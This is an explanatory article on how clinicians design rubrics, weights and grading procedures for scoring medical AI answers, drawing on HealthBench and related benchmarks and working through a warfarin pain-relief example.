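# How clinicians build scoring rubrics for medical AI answers, and where the process fails

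## What a medical rubric is and how it yields a score

A medical rubric is a list of criteria for grading an AI system's answer to a health question. Each criterion describes one thing the answer should contain or avoid, and carries a number of points. A grader marks each criterion as met or not met, and the points add up to a score. The grader may be a physician but is usually a language model, the same kind of system that wrote the answer.

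Medical AI answers matter because so many people now read them. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) cites a figure of over 40 million people a day taking health questions to ChatGPT in early 2026. Most of these questions have no answer key, so clinicians write or check the rubrics used to score the answers. They decide which aspects of quality count, what a particular patient's case requires, and how many points each criterion is worth. A grader applies a mistaken criterion the same way it applies a sound one, so errors in the rubric become errors in the score.

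### Why exam questions and reference answers fall short

For years developers tested medical language models mainly with multiple-choice questions from doctors' exams. These are easy to mark, but the best models now score close to the maximum. Ethan Goh, who directs a Stanford group that evaluates AI, called such tests saturated in a post quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) tested fourteen models on four medical question sets, and the strongest scored 94.7% on questions from the US licensing exam.

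That figure is weak evidence of what a model will write without four options to choose from. When Nananukul and Kejriwal removed the choices from the exam questions, the models' mean accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. The two models built for medicine dropped the most. *ROUNDS* (2026) reports a similar gap in diagnosis. Seven models averaged 76.9% with options and 57.0% without, and on one public dermatology set the average fell from 79.7% to 44.3%. Some of this may be because certain exam questions make little sense without their options, but that seems unlikely to explain gaps this large.

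Even a model that did well on multiple-choice questions with the options removed would show only that it can name the right diagnosis or drug. A message from a worried parent or a junior doctor may leave out something important, and the reply has to get the urgency and wording right as well as the facts. Multiple-choice tests don't measure how a model handles missing information, urgency or wording.

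An alternative to a rubric is for an expert to write one good answer and for a program to measure how closely the AI's answer resembles it. The standard measures, BLEU and ROUGE, count shared words and word sequences. *Reinventing Clinical Dialogue* (2025) points out that two statements with the same clinical meaning can therefore score very low. *RadSEM* (2026), on radiology reports, notes that the overlap stays high even when a report drops a "no" or puts the finding on the wrong side of the body.

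*Evaluating Small Open LLMs for Medical Question Answering* (Buskila, 2026) gives an example in which models were asked about the genetic causes of hereditary multiple osteochondromas, a bone disorder. One model named the wrong gene, GNAS. Another named EXT1 and EXT2, the genes in the reference answer. The wrong answer scored slightly higher on word overlap with the reference (0.27 against 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1) because both texts used the same generic phrasing. A language model acting as judge gave the wrong answer 0.00 and the right one 0.92.

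A judge that understands paraphrase solves the problem of wording, but it still compares every answer with a single reference. Another of Buskila's questions was whether alprazolam, a sedative, can lower blood pressure. According to the reference answer, it worked as well as a standard drug in emergency patients with very high readings. The judge gave 0.83 to a simple yes and 0.04 to a caution that doctors do not typically use alprazolam for high blood pressure, although many clinicians would surely prefer the second reply. Buskila warns that the judge was only moderately consistent on this set of questions, but the gap here clearly arose because the judge measured agreement with a narrow reference.

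### Criteria, weights and graders

A rubric replaces the single reference with many small yes-or-no questions. In the alprazolam case, one criterion could give credit for stating that the drug can lower blood pressure and another for stating that it is not a usual treatment, so an answer could earn both. Google Research turned rating scales for health answers into longer lists of yes-or-no items, and reports that the simpler format leaves less room for subjective interpretation and gives more consistent grades.

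*OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) reproduces four criteria from a rubric in HealthBench, a test that the AI company OpenAI released in May 2025. The rubric scores answers to a user who is treating a patient with haemophilia, a clotting disorder. The patient is bleeding into a joint, clotting factor has not stopped the bleeding, and the patient's blood pressure is falling. One criterion reads "Mentions fluid resuscitation" and carries +7 points. Another reads "Fails to direct the user to call emergency" and carries −10. The other two give +10 for telling the user in the first sentence or two to call for help, and +8 for giving a specific dose of clotting factor.

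The number attached to each criterion is its signed weight, which is positive for desired content and negative for an error, an unsafe recommendation or, as here, a dangerous omission. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) cite a HealthBench example of bad advice, "Recommends a double-dose of warfarin after missing a dose", weighted −8. Warfarin is a blood thinner, and too much of it causes bleeding. They graded Google's AI-written search summaries against HealthBench rubrics, and about 30% of the criteria they used were negative.

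An answer meets a negative criterion by doing something it shouldn't, so it meets the warfarin criterion by giving the dangerous advice. Language models acting as graders make mistakes on these criteria. *Baichuan-M2* (Baichuan-M2 Team, 2025), which describes how the Chinese company Baichuan built a medical language model, reports that the grader often judged whether the answer was good or bad instead of whether the unwanted behaviour was present. The team therefore wrote separate grading instructions for positive and negative criteria.

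### From verdicts to a score

The usual score is the sum of the points of all met criteria, divided by the highest total an answer could reach, which is the sum of the positive weights alone:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_j w_j m_j}{\sum_{j:\,w_j>0} w_j}$$

Here $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$, and $m_j$ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. The result is then limited to the range 0 to 1.

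If a rubric has three criteria worth +8, +5 and −7, an answer that meets the +8 and −7 criteria earns 8 − 7 = 1 point. The maximum is 8 + 5 = 13, so the answer scores 1/13, or 0.08. Without the error that met the −7 criterion, it would have scored 8/13, or 0.62.

Negative weights appear only in the numerator, so an answer gains no points by avoiding errors. How much an error lowers the score also depends on the rubric's total positive points. The −7 above lowers the score by 0.54 because the rubric has only 13 positive points. In a longer rubric with 70 positive points, the same error would lower the score by 0.10.

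The haemophilia case shows how much one sentence can change a score. The answer that Ravichandran and colleagues graded recommended fluids but gave no dose of clotting factor and never told the user to call for help. On these four criteria, it earned 7 points and lost 10, for a total of −3 out of a possible 25, or −0.12. An opening line telling the user to call the emergency team would have earned another 10 points and avoided the 10-point penalty, raising the score to 0.68.

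How a result like −0.12 affects a model's final score depends on when scores are limited to the 0–1 range, and accounts differ on this. Ravichandran and colleagues raise each negative answer score to zero before averaging. Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026), in *JHealthBench-L*, a Japanese adaptation of HealthBench, average first and limit only the mean, which they present as the original method. Agnoli and colleagues do the same, and *InclusionMed* (2026) describes the same order for HealthBench Professional, a later test built from clinicians' own chats. If one answer scores −0.12 and another 0.60, averaging first gives 0.24, while raising the negative score to zero first gives 0.30. Raising negative scores first gives a harmful answer with a negative score the same zero as a blank one. When the limit applies only to the mean, a published score of zero may represent a mean below zero.

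Either way, the formula lets an answer that misses a crucial warning make up the lost points through several minor merits. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) call this kind of scoring compensatory in *ClinConsensus*, and their Chinese test of 2,500 cases scores answers differently. Each case has exactly 30 equally weighted criteria, and an answer scores zero unless it meets at least ten. Credit then rises in equal steps, from 1/21 for 10 criteria to 11/21 for 20 and full marks for all 30. The best model they tested met 52.1% of the criteria on average but scored only 32.9% under the threshold. They acknowledge that equal weights cannot distinguish a grave error from a trivial one.

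Their threshold of ten also helps with interpreting any rubric score. Zheng and colleagues had physicians answer 285 of the cases, and a separate group of physicians graded the answers. On average, the answers met 10.19 of the 30 criteria, about a third. Competent doctors can score this low because people leave a great deal unsaid when they write a reply, and on a long list of criteria each omission loses a mark. A score of 0.5 is therefore useful for comparing answers graded on the same rubric, but it is weak evidence of whether an answer was safe.

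### HealthBench as the model for later work

The designers of most later medical rubrics borrowed from HealthBench or reacted against it. HealthBench consists of 5,000 conversations, each ending with a user message that the model under test must answer. Each conversation has its own rubric, with a median of 11 criteria per conversation and 48,562 in total. According to HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025), 262 physicians practising in 60 countries wrote the rubrics. *Health-SCORE* (2026) reports that the work took them eleven months.

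Each criterion belongs to one of five core dimensions, which HealthBench calls axes. Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, a UK government version of the test for anyone to run, lists their shares:

| Core dimension | What its criteria cover | Share of criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Whether the answer includes the important steps, risks and next actions | 39% |
| Accuracy | Whether the facts are right and doubt is expressed where evidence is weak | 33% |
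| Context awareness | Whether the answer fits the user's situation and seeks missing details | 16% |
| Communication quality | Whether the answer is clear and at the right technical level | 8% |
| Instruction following | Whether the answer does what the user requested, within the limits of safety | 4% |

Scores for each dimension show where a model loses points. In the study by Agnoli and colleagues, Google's search summaries earned 38.2% of the available points overall. Omissions hurt them far more than errors did, as they earned 54.2% for accuracy but only 21.6% for completeness. Part of that gap may reflect length, since the summaries were somewhat shorter than the answers HealthBench was designed to grade.

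Each conversation also has a separate label for one of seven themes, including emergency referrals, global health and responding under uncertainty. Most criteria apply to a single conversation, but 34 "consensus" criteria recur across many. OpenAI included these only where physicians agreed on them. OpenAI also set aside 1,000 conversations that were especially difficult for models as HealthBench Hard.

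GPT-4.1, an OpenAI language model, does the grading automatically. It receives the conversation, the reply and one criterion, returns a verdict, and repeats this separately for each criterion. To check its grading, OpenAI collected 60,896 verdicts from 186 of the physicians. Borgohain and Mariathas report that GPT-4.1 agreed with the physicians about as well as the physicians agreed with one another. But the check covered only the 34 consensus criteria, so it provides little evidence of how well GPT-4.1 grades the thousands of criteria that physicians wrote for individual cases.

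The choice of grader can also shift the result. Inspect Evals used a smaller model, GPT-4o mini, as the grader and obtained 0.22 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, whereas OpenAI had published 0.16. Both reported 0.32 for GPT-4o. Comparing scores from different graders is therefore risky.

Zheng and colleagues point out that language models generated most of the conversations. The physicians therefore wrote their criteria mostly for artificial patients.

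### How the Baichuan-M2 team built its rubrics

Developers use HealthBench to test finished models. Developers also use rubrics in training, where the rubric score serves as a reward and the model learns to write answers that score higher. Training needs far more rubrics than testing, and few companies could pay physicians to write them all by hand.

The Baichuan-M2 team needed rubrics for training and began by having language models write them, guided by a few examples. The resulting rubrics repeated much the same criteria from case to case, and some did not fully cover the core points of their case. *Health-SCORE*, which uses a general list of criteria, includes an example of such a repeatable criterion: "The response suggests consulting healthcare provider." It would fit almost any conversation, unlike the haemophilia criterion on fluids, which fits very few.

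The team's answer was a procedure in five steps, with experts and language models taking turns:

1. Medical experts define the core dimensions, according to where the cases come from and how the model will be used.
2. Language models propose a large set of candidate criteria for those dimensions.
3. The company's clinical experts select the criteria that reflect what is particular to each case, and adapt them.
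4. Experts give each selected criterion an integer weight from −10 to 10 to reflect its importance.
5. Language models take the finished rubrics as examples, or "seed data", and produce many more.

(The team's paper uses "rubric" for a single criterion as well as for the whole list, which can confuse a reader who comes to it from HealthBench.)

The expert selection in step 3 directly addresses uniformity, but it is less certain that the process prevents missing core points. Setting dimensions in advance makes the model less likely to overlook a whole area, such as medical ethics. However, an expert who picks from a list of candidates can easily miss a point that none of them mentions, and a busy expert may well find it easier to approve a plausible criterion than to think of a missing one. Much depends on how freely the experts added their own criteria, and the team describes the step as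 selecting and customising.

In step 5, language models write the rubrics again. Faults in their earlier rubrics had prompted the procedure, but now they have expert examples to imitate. The team later trained a dedicated model for the job. In describing the five steps, the team does not report how many experts took part or how they settled disagreements over weights.

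## Setting the core dimensions

In Baichuan's procedure, experts first defined the core dimensions, and every rubric team does this in some form. Clinicians decide which aspects of an answer's quality matter for the task and the reader, and how many headings to sort them under. They also decide whether to combine the results into one score or report each dimension separately. These choices shape the later steps, because clinicians who write criteria under a list of headings are unlikely to write any for an aspect the list leaves out.

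### Different readers, different dimensions

There is no standard list of dimensions for grading medical AI answers. In *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care*, Yang, Ko and Woo (2026) reviewed 71 studies in which people graded health answers from language models. The studies varied considerably in how they named and defined the qualities they graded. The reviewers merged similar qualities into six: accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity, safety and consistency.

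Studies emphasized different dimensions depending on who would use the answer. Studies of clinicians' tools more often checked agreement with guidelines and internal consistency, while studies of tools for patients and the public more often checked whether readers could understand the answer and whether it might harm them. *Empowering Informal Caregivers of Persons With Early-Stage Dementia by Large Language Models* goes further, with nine items for family caregivers that include whether the advice is actionable and whether the reader is satisfied overall. A rubric for hospital specialists would probably leave both out.

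Few teams write their dimensions from scratch. The Rwandan study *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings* adapted a framework from earlier work on Med-PaLM 2, Google's medical model. Borrowing a framework saves effort and makes results easier to compare, but the team also inherits its gaps. *Quality Assessment of Physician Discharge Summaries* describes a more deliberate method for grading the letters that hospital doctors write when a patient goes home. A panel started with 43 criteria and reduced them to 12 items under three headings through repeated rounds of structured discussion. A team grading AI answers could use the same method.

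### Four sets compared

Three recent studies each graded answers on a set of dimensions different from HealthBench's five. In *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues, 2026), six Kenyan family physicians graded answers to 507 cases that local nurses wrote. The answers came from five language models and 51 Kenyan doctors, most of them less than a year into practice. *WHBench* (Maurya, Govindgari and Kumar, 2026) tested 22 models on 47 questions about women's health, keeping four of HealthBench's dimensions and adding four more. *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 models on the records of patients with one type of throat cancer.

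| Set | Core dimensions | How graders mark | How results are reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 5: accuracy, completeness, context awareness, communication quality, instruction following | Met or not met, mostly on criteria for one conversation | One score, with a breakdown by dimension |
| Mwaniki and colleagues | 11: guideline alignment, expert knowledge, clarity, logical structure, local context, demographic bias, likelihood of harm, severity of harm, omissions, unnecessary content, understanding of the question | A score from 1 to 5 for each dimension | Eleven separate scores |
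| WHBench | 8: clinical accuracy, completeness, safety, communication, instruction following, equity, uncertainty, guideline adherence | The same 23 criteria for every question, most of them pass or fail | One score from 0 to 100%, plus pass rates |
| Zhang and colleagues | 5: decision quality, evidence grounding, status determination, evidence faithfulness, safety adherence | Criteria for one patient at one point in care | Five separate scores, with decision quality as the main one |

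HealthBench is the only one of the four without a heading for safety or harm, but its criteria cover safety under other headings. In the Japanese adaptation by Hisada and colleagues, the most severe penalties, from −8 to −10 points, fell mainly on completeness criteria, so someone looking for dangerous answers in a HealthBench breakdown would have to look under completeness. The cancer set has no heading for communication, presumably because its readers are specialists.

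### One score or several

A single score makes it easy to rank models, and graders can agree on the ranking even when they disagree on individual answers. Maurya and colleagues used two language models as graders. The graders put an answer in the same band (correct, partially correct or incorrect) only 51.6% of the time, but they ranked the 22 models in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.916.

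Models with similar total scores can pose very different risks. On WHBench, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 67.1% and GPT-5.4 scored 66.8%, but the primary grader found unsafe advice or a dangerous omission in 27.0% of Claude's answers and 47.5% of GPT-5.4's. WHBench penalises safety failures more heavily than formatting faults, but by its published points, an answer that gave unsafe advice and passed every other criterion would still score 92.7%, above the 80% required for "correct".

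The total score also depends on how many criteria each dimension contains. Hisada and colleagues' version of HealthBench has 442 criteria for completeness and 75 for communication. Unless the weights offset this difference, completeness counts for about six times as much as communication, even if no one intended it to.

The Kenyan results show how separate scores can help. The doctors averaged 4.86 out of 5 for avoiding demographic bias and 4.33 for attention to local conditions, but only 2.58 for including all the critical information. An average of all eleven scores would be about 3.5, which would suggest mediocre answers overall and hide the specific problem of omissions. The doctors may have left information out because they wrote briefly, as if advising a nurse. Their median answer was 100 words, while the models' medians ranged from 377 to 1,015.

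Zhang and colleagues refuse to combine the dimensions into one composite score, and one of their experiments supports this choice. They gave 30 models the same patient cases with either a focused question or a detailed checklist of what to address. The checklist raised average decision quality in 28 models, but it also lowered evidence faithfulness in 28, as answers added claims that the patient's record didn't support. A composite score might have shown little change because the gain would have offset the loss.

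With separate scores, someone choosing between two models still has to decide which dimension matters most. Zhang and colleagues settle this in advance by naming decision quality as the primary result. This seems a sensible compromise, since readers can compare one number and still see the other four.

### From a dimension to something gradable

A grader can't mark an answer for "safety" without knowing what safety requires in that case. Zhang and colleagues use three tiers to turn such labels into criteria. They studied nasopharyngeal carcinoma, a cancer of the upper throat behind the nose. They built 941 cases from the records of 405 patients at two Chinese hospitals, each set at one decision point, with all later information withheld.

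The top tier is the five dimensions, which stay the same for every patient:

- Decision quality is whether the final judgement or plan was appropriate.
- Evidence grounding is whether the answer found and used the key facts in the record.
- Status determination is whether it correctly judged the patient's current state, and whether the evidence was sufficient for the decision.
- Evidence faithfulness is whether it avoided inventing or distorting facts about the patient.
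- Safety adherence is whether it stayed within clinical safety limits.

In the second tier, three radiation oncologists defined what each dimension requires in each of six phases of care: work-up, diagnosis, staging, treatment, toxicity (side effects) and follow-up. During work-up, safety includes waiting for the necessary tests before giving a firm conclusion. During staging, when doctors establish how far the cancer has spread, it means not assigning a higher or lower stage than the findings support. During follow-up, it includes investigating suspicious findings without delay. The oncologists wrote these goals as reusable templates, with blanks for patient facts and a rule for when each template applies.

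The third tier fills in each template with facts from a patient's record. One evidence-grounding template for the work-up phase requires the answer to identify the patient's main symptoms. The record for Case 25 lists a lump on the left side of the neck, present for 20 days, so the criterion requires the answer to report the lump, its side and its duration. A grader can check that directly against the text. A later scan showed that the tumour had invaded the fat beside the throat but had not clearly destroyed bone at the base of the skull. The staging criterion therefore requires the answer to assign category T2, a measure of the tumour's local extent, from those findings.

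A language model helped fill in the templates, and the oncologists reviewed every criterion. The process produced 17,688 criteria, or about 19 per case.

Some dimensions remained hard to grade even in this form. Three physicians graded a sample of 108 answers. On average, pairs of them agreed on about 78% of criteria for decision quality and for evidence grounding, but only 69% for status determination, although all three dimensions used the same four possible outcomes. Whether the evidence is sufficient for a decision is a matter of judgement, even with a template. The method's success may also depend partly on the disease, whose treatment follows a well-defined pathway. Zhang and colleagues think others could adapt the method to different cancers and chronic diseases, but they tested it only on this one. Templates would probably be harder to write for a worried member of the public with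 three vague complaints.

### What medical education supplies

Medical schools have long had to grade open-ended clinical performance. Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026), in *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning*, draw on three of their methods, among other sources:

- **Key-feature problems** test only the critical decisions in a case. For a rubric, they suggest defining completeness by the steps that matter, so that an answer gains nothing from length alone.
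- **Script concordance tests** give a candidate a case and a possible diagnosis, then add a new finding and ask how it changes the likelihood of that diagnosis. Examiners compare the reply with the judgements of an expert panel. This offers a way to grade how an answer handles uncertainty.
- **Objective structured clinical examinations** send students through a series of stations, where examiners mark what they can observe. They are a precedent for grading communication.

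Jiang and colleagues combine these ideas with earlier AI tests into seven dimensions: factual accuracy, reasoning process, diagnostic reasoning, reasoning about time, uncertainty, safety and communication. Graders score most parts of each dimension from 1 to 5, using a description of each score that gives them much more guidance than the dimension's name alone. For uncertainty, an answer that only tells the reader to consult a doctor gets a 2, and one that names the source of the doubt, such as a missing chest X-ray, gets a 3. To score higher, an answer must express confidence in proportion to the evidence.

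The proposal, first released in September 2026, is untested, so for now it is best read as a set of reasoned design choices. Jiang and colleagues say they don't yet know whether different graders would give the same scores, whether the rubric measures what it is meant to, or whether it is useful in practice. Even trained examiners reached only fair-to-good agreement when using the Assessment of Reasoning Tool, one of the teaching instruments the proposal draws on.

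One of those choices is meant to keep a high composite score from hiding a dangerous answer. Clinicians write each case and, before seeing any answers, list its critical hazards, the actions or omissions they consider unacceptable, any time limit, and the acceptable alternatives. An answer with one of these errors gets a separate safety flag. Clear writing and sound reasoning elsewhere can raise its other scores, but they can't remove the flag. The composite score is optional, and anyone who reports it must report the flag beside it. An answer without a flag isn't necessarily safe, since the flag covers only the errors the clinicians foresaw.

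### How the choice of dimensions goes wrong

Dimensions can overlap, so an answer can lose points several times for one error. WHBench lists numerical precision and the absence of factual errors as criteria under clinical accuracy, and dosage accuracy and the absence of unsafe advice under safety. An answer with a single wrong dose could fail all four. Under the published point values, that would lower its score by about 21 percentage points, while failing dosage accuracy alone would lower it by less than 5. A wrong dose may well deserve the larger penalty, but clinicians should set that weight explicitly. Otherwise, the penalty depends on how many of the four criteria a grader applies.

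Reporting each dimension separately does not entirely solve this. In the cancer benchmark, a wrong stage can lower the scores for decision quality, status determination and safety adherence. No composite adds up the three scores, but a reader could still mistake one weakness for three. The median model broke at least one safety criterion in 87.7% of staging cases, against 22.1% of diagnosis cases, probably in part because of this overlap.

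Overlap between dimensions is harder to notice when their names differ. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a survey of studies using language models as graders, groups correctness, faithfulness, hallucination and medical consistency together. A team that scored two of these separately could easily penalise the same false statement twice. Jiang and colleagues' remedy is to record each error once, under a primary heading, and to lower a second score only if the error has a distinct consequence. For example, a model that fails to ask an essential question gets a lower score for seeking information, but its summary of the patient loses marks only if the summary itself is defective.

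Some related dimensions, such as the likelihood and severity of harm, deserve separate scores because a rare but grave danger calls for a different response from a common but minor one. The Kenyan physicians rated the two separately, and the doctors' answers averaged 3.68 for likelihood and 3.16 for severity.

Teams also leave dimensions out. Matsuoka, Takahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Oriented Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care*, reviewed 247 studies published up to early 2025. Accuracy appeared in 57.9% of them, privacy in two studies and security in none. Rubrics have less need to cover privacy and security, since both depend largely on the system that handles the data, which a grader can't see in an answer. The review's figure of 37.7% for fairness and inclusiveness is more questionable, because Matsuoka and colleagues sorted studies by keyword, and the keywords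 for that category included "concise" and "comprehensive", which have little to do with fairness.

A rubric can also include a dimension but cover only part of it. The Kenyan physicians graded bias, and every model averaged above 4.9 out of 5. WHBench has two criteria for equity, one for avoiding bias and one for taking account of social conditions such as income, insurance and access to care. Models met the bias criterion in 78.0% to 92.9% of answers, but the social conditions criterion in only 0.7% to 19.1%. The second result probably exaggerates the failure, because WHBench applies its criteria to every question, including one on the diagnostic thresholds for polycystic ovary syndrome, where a good answer might reasonably say nothing about insurance. Still, a rubric that checked only for bias would not have shown that models often leave out social conditions.

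Finally, a label can be too vague to help anyone write or grade criteria. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) includes a general rubric of 12 criteria, which the researchers wrote as a baseline. Its first criterion under "factual accuracy" requires the response to be medically accurate and free of factual errors, which adds almost nothing to the heading.

Vague dimensions also make graders less consistent. Maurya and colleagues measured agreement between their two graders with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.641 for instruction following but only 0.285 for communication, 0.190 for uncertainty and 0.153 for equity. The equity figure is low partly because kappa tends to be low when nearly all verdicts are alike, and the two graders gave the same verdict 91.7% of the time. Maurya and colleagues still call for tighter definitions and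 worked examples, especially for equity. A clinician who receives only the heading "equity" has to guess which social facts matter for the patient.

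## Choosing criteria for the individual case

Once the core dimensions are settled, a clinician decides what a good answer to one particular conversation must contain and avoid. Suppose a 71-year-old on warfarin writes that one knee is sore and asks which painkiller to buy at the pharmacy. Five criteria can be enough for a question this simple, but choosing the right ones takes several steps.

### Reading the conversation

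The most important fact is that the patient takes warfarin, which slows clotting. Doctors adjust its dose using the INR, a regular blood test that measures how long the blood takes to clot. Ibuprofen, which many people would take for a sore knee, raises the risk of serious bleeding when combined with warfarin because it irritates the stomach lining and hampers platelets, the blood cells that start a clot. Naproxen and aspirin belong to the same family of anti-inflammatory drugs and carry the same risk.

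The usual alternative is paracetamol, known as acetaminophen in the United States. Most adults can take up to 4 grams in 24 hours, though doctors often set a lower limit for people who are frail or underweight or who have liver disease. Paracetamol is safer here, but several days of regular use can still raise the INR in people taking warfarin.

Even a physician who is sure of these facts should check them against current prescribing guidance, because the grader will apply whatever number the criterion contains. *MedRealMM* (Zhou, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a test built from online consultations in China, includes an athlete's foot case in which a language model drafted a criterion requiring treatment to continue for two to four weeks after the symptoms disappear. The reviewing physician changed this to two to four weeks of treatment, plus one or two weeks after the symptoms disappear. Under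 the draft, an answer with the correct duration could have lost the points.

The clinician also notes that the user hasn't mentioned other medicines, liver disease, alcohol or a recent fall. The user is a member of the public about to choose a medicine from a shelf, so an answer that warns only against "NSAIDs", the medical abbreviation for anti-inflammatory drugs, may not stop them buying ibuprofen.

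### From notes to checkable statements

A first set of notes might list a dozen points. The answer should warn against ibuprofen, warn against naproxen and aspirin, explain the bleeding risk, suggest paracetamol, give a dose limit, mention the INR and describe signs of bleeding. It might also recommend rest and ice, ask about other medicines or a fall, suggest talking to the pharmacist and show sympathy. It must not tell the user that ibuprofen is safe.

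The clinician then turns the notes into criteria. *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026), which tests AI assistants that work with patients' records, gives useful rules for this. The researchers wrote them as instructions for a language model, but they would suit a physician equally well. Each criterion must have its own yes-or-no verdict and contain actual values. For a kidney test, "The answer correctly cites creatinine as 0.9 mg/dL" is better under these rules than a criterion that the answer merely mentions the result. Similarly, "gives safe dosing advice" should become "gives a limit of no more than 4 grams in 24 hours". Vague wording can also lead graders to fall back on an overall impression, according to older research on educational testing that *ExecRubrics* (2026) cites.

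Another rule is that when a claim is debatable, the criterion should test the reasoning rather than a particular conclusion. Ibuprofen gel is an example in the warfarin case. The skin absorbs much less of the drug than the gut does, so clinicians may reasonably differ on whether someone on warfarin can use the gel. The simplest solution is to require a warning only about tablets, so that an answer's view on gels doesn't affect its score.

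The next step is to merge duplicate notes. The notes on ibuprofen, on naproxen and aspirin, and on the bleeding risk are all meant to stop the user from taking an anti-inflammatory tablet. If each became a criterion, an answer that omitted the warning would lose points three times. One criterion can cover all three notes, with the drug names as examples.

Deciding which criteria are too minor to keep is harder. Rest and ice are sensible advice, but an answer that omits them is just as safe. Sympathy is pleasant, but most models express it anyway. "Talk to your pharmacist" is similarly minor because it would fit almost any question about medicines.

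The criterion that the answer should ask about other medicines or a fall is the hardest to decide on. Models tend to be weak at asking such questions. When *InclusionMed* sorted the criteria of HealthBench Professional into eight types, the ten leading models did worst on gathering and clarifying information, with a median of 66.1% of the available points. Zhou and colleagues found a similar weakness at the history-taking stage of consultations, where the original doctors' replies scored about 70% and every model scored below 50%. An author who routinely drops criteria about questions will therefore miss a common fault. In this case, though, the user can get safe advice without answering any questions first, so the criterion can be dropped. A second physician might well keep it, because a swollen knee after a fall could mean bleeding into the joint. Adding a suddenly swollen knee to the warning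 signs covers part of that concern.

That leaves five criteria:

| Criterion | Reason for keeping it |
|---|---|
| Warns the user not to take anti-inflammatory tablets, such as ibuprofen, naproxen or aspirin, for the pain | This is the main danger, and the user may not know about it |
| Suggests paracetamol and gives a limit of no more than 4 grams in 24 hours | The user asked what to take, and too much paracetamol damages the liver |
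| Mentions that regular use of paracetamol can affect clotting tests | The clinic may need to check the INR sooner |
| Names at least two warning signs that need urgent help, such as black stools, blood in the urine or a suddenly swollen knee | The user has to recognise bleeding at home |
| Says that ibuprofen tablets are safe for this user (negative criterion) | Following this advice could cause serious harm |

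The second criterion contains two requirements, and a stricter author would split it. Each criterion also needs a weight, which is negative for the last one.

The first and last criteria together separate three kinds of answer. An answer that warns against ibuprofen meets the first, one that recommends it meets the last, and one that never mentions it meets neither. The last criterion would duplicate the first if it were worded "Fails to warn against ibuprofen", because an answer would meet it exactly when it missed the first. HealthBench's haemophilia rubric has a pair much like that duplicate, on telling the user to call for help. Such a pair can be a deliberate way to make one point count more, but an author should not create one by accident.

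*Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* handles dangerous recommendations slightly differently, by giving credit when they are absent. A reply that discussed knee exercises but ignored the question about painkillers would therefore earn credit for not recommending ibuprofen, whereas a negative criterion, which only deducts points when the recommendation appears, would give it none.

Negative criteria can also change which answers score highest. In the tests by Zhou and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 met more positive criteria than the doctors' original replies, but the doctors scored higher because their replies met fewer negative criteria. Yet the number of negative criteria per rubric in the set ranges from zero to seven.

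### Starting from answers instead of a blank page

A clinician can also write criteria after comparing real answers. *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) describes this approach for software that turns recorded consultations into chart notes. Twenty clinicians worked on 823 cases. For each case, a clinician read three to five versions of the note, picked the best and the worst, and then wrote the criteria. The rubrics had a median of five criteria each.

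The researchers then checked whether each rubric reproduced the choice of the clinician who wrote it. A language model scored the best and worst notes three times each, and the rubric passed only if the lowest score for the best note was above the highest score for the worst. Of the 5,797 rubrics, 3,060 passed, so experts often fail to write criteria that distinguish a good note from a bad one, even when they have just picked out both.

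The method keeps the author's attention on differences that actually occur, but the author may overlook whatever all the versions have in common. If none of the draft answers to the warfarin question mentioned the INR, a clinician comparing them could easily forget it too. Listing the essential points before reading the answers would be a sensible precaution.

### Four ways to settle the list

So far one physician has made every decision, but test builders usually want more than one opinion. For HealthBench Professional, the 2026 test of clinicians' own chats, physicians write the rubrics and settle their differences through adjudication. Zhou and colleagues have physicians correct a machine draft. In *MedDialogRubrics*, Gong, Fang and colleagues (2026) put each machine-written criterion to a vote. For their Chinese test, Zheng and colleagues have physicians write a fixed number of criteria.

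| Test | Who writes the first draft | How the list becomes final | Criteria per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Professional (525 cases) | Physicians | Adjudication | Varies |
| Zhou and colleagues (5,620 cases) | A language model | The model revises the draft until physicians have no further changes | 3 to 19 |
| Gong and colleagues (5,200 cases) | Language models | Three experts vote to keep or delete each criterion, and two must vote to keep it | About 12 on average |
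| Zheng and colleagues (2,500 cases) | Physicians | A second physician reviews every case | Exactly 30 |

**Writing with adjudication.** Physicians who start from the conversation aren't steered by machine-generated suggestions about what matters. But annotation is relatively expensive, which Zhou and colleagues give as a reason for using another method. Adjudication also needs clear rules. *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), a test of how well AI agents summarise clinical research, calls for physicians reviewing the same rubric to work independently, then settle their differences in writing before the text is final. The physician review was still under way when the first version of the paper appeared, so the procedure is more a plan than a tested method.

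In the warfarin case, one physician might want a paracetamol limit of 4 grams, and another might want 3 grams because of the patient's age. An adjudicator could choose one, but if both limits are defensible, a criterion of "no more than 4 grams" is probably better because answers giving either limit would meet it.

**Revising a machine draft.** Zhou and colleagues give a language model the conversation, including any photographs or test reports the patient uploaded, and the real doctor's reply, and the model drafts a rubric from them. Physicians point out missing criteria, wrong weights and overlooked risks, and the model revises the draft. This repeats until the physicians have no further changes, which in practice took three rounds.

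Starting from a real reply keeps the draft close to clinical practice, but it could turn one doctor's habits into requirements. If the original doctor had recommended a heat pad for the knee, the draft might include a criterion for heat pads. Physicians are supposed to remove such criteria during revision. The grader never sees the doctor's reply, so it can't mark an answer down just for differing from that reply.

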